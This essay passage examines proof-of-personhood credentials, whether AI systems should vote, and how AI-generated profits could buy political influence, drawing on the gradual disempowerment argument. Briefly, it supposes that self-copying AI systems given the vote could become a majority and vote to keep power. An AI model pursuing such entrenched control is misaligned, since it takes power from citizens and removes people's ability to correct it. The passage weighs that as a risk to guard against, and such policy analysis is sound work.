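### Humans who follow an AI's advice

Credentials cannot detect a voter who asks an AI how to vote and follows its advice, because she is a real person who votes once and her reasons are private. A separate rule meant to keep AI's judgement out of elections would therefore fail.

The one-identity limit can achieve its more modest aim, which is to hold a voter with a thousand AI advisers to one ballot and a fan with a thousand agents to one hat. Where good advice itself gives people an unfair advantage, organisers do better to remove the advantage, as Boston did, than to restrict the advice.

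Attempts to ban AI assistance would also catch people who depend on it. Adler and colleagues describe a man who lost the ability to speak fluently and now uses an AI version of his own voice. Companies that screen out artificial voices to stop fraud keep flagging his calls. A better detector would flag him more reliably, but a credential would let him prove that he is a person.

The limit can't stop voters who consult the same model from sharing its mistakes, even when each voter is a unique, eligible human.

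Enforcement also requires somebody in charge. A city can decide who enters its school lottery, but according to the Gradient Institute's *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, agents on the open internet meet through public infrastructure that no central authority governs and that lacks, among other things, standards for identifying them. Separate rules will therefore work best in mechanisms where someone already controls who can enter.

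### AI systems with moral standing

If some AI systems come to have interests that matter morally, a credential that requires a human body will exclude them by design. Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being, and state that this implies no view on whether future AI systems should count as moral or legal persons.

Leibo and colleagues offer a partial answer. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart, so an AI system might be open to punishment without having a vote. The same approach could give it legal protection without a vote, as the Whanganui River has in New Zealand. In 2017 the country made the river a legal person, without claiming that it was conscious, to recognise the duties that local Māori owe it as an ancestor.

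Leibo and colleagues hold that personhood is always a collective decision and never a fact to be discovered. This view works well for rivers but badly for anyone capable of voting. If personhood is only a collective decision, it is hard to explain why societies were wrong to deny it to slaves or women. People who think those decisions were mistaken, and not just out of date, will want a better reason for excluding an AI system than the convenience of existing voters.

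The ease of copying AI systems is a reason to exclude them from voting, though Shulman and Bostrom argued that it would apply equally to humans who could duplicate themselves. But it doesn't justify excluding AI systems forever. If an authority could count them and control their copying, most of the case for exclusion would disappear, and Shulman and Bostrom's idea that copies share one vote would become practical. An expiry date on the human-only rule would at least force people to reconsider it.

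Unjustly excluding AI systems from voting can do great harm while it lasts, but a later government can end it. If a government mistakenly gives the vote to AI systems that can copy themselves, they could become a majority and vote to keep that power. This is a good reason to be slow to give AI systems the vote in public elections. It is a much weaker reason to deny them other protections, such as limits on how people may treat them, because these don't lead to control of the government.

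### When profits buy votes

The table treats each mechanism separately, but money moves between them. An AI that wins $2 million in a prediction market has improved some prices. Its owner could then rent about 143,000 Idena-style identities for a session at $14 each, or legally spend the money on persuasion and lobbying. Profits from a mechanism that does well on all three questions can thus fund damage to one that doesn't.

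In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this argument. They expect people to lose influence gradually as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even if no AI seizes power. Losing influence in one of these areas leads to losing it in others, because companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Using one institution to repair another can also backfire. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost their job, people come to depend more on the state while its need for them shrinks.

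Kulveit and colleagues list limits on AI ownership of assets and participation in markets among the possible remedies, but they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule prevents, the harder companies will try to get round it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't. Banning AI agents from markets altogether would also be easy to evade as long as human traders can place the orders that an AI recommends.

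Controlling what the money can buy makes more sense. Secret ballots make bought votes unreliable, spending limits and disclosure restrain campaigns, and taxes on AI profits, which Kulveit and colleagues also suggest, reduce the sums involved. Most of these rules can be uniform, since a fortune made by an AI distorts an election in the same way as one made from oil. But they may not be enough. States that rely on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies might become less responsive too, even if every citizen still had one vote.

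Nobody knows how far this will go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. The criticism applies most to the most extreme outcomes, in which people have lost nearly all their influence. It matters less for campaign money, which can distort an election without further technological progress.

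Kulveit and colleagues also suggest making more use of AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with other AI systems, and of prediction markets that estimate what would happen under different policies. The table allows both. A delegate can strengthen a person's voice only if the mechanism still counts people rather than agents. Closing prediction markets to AI agents would make the forecasts worse.
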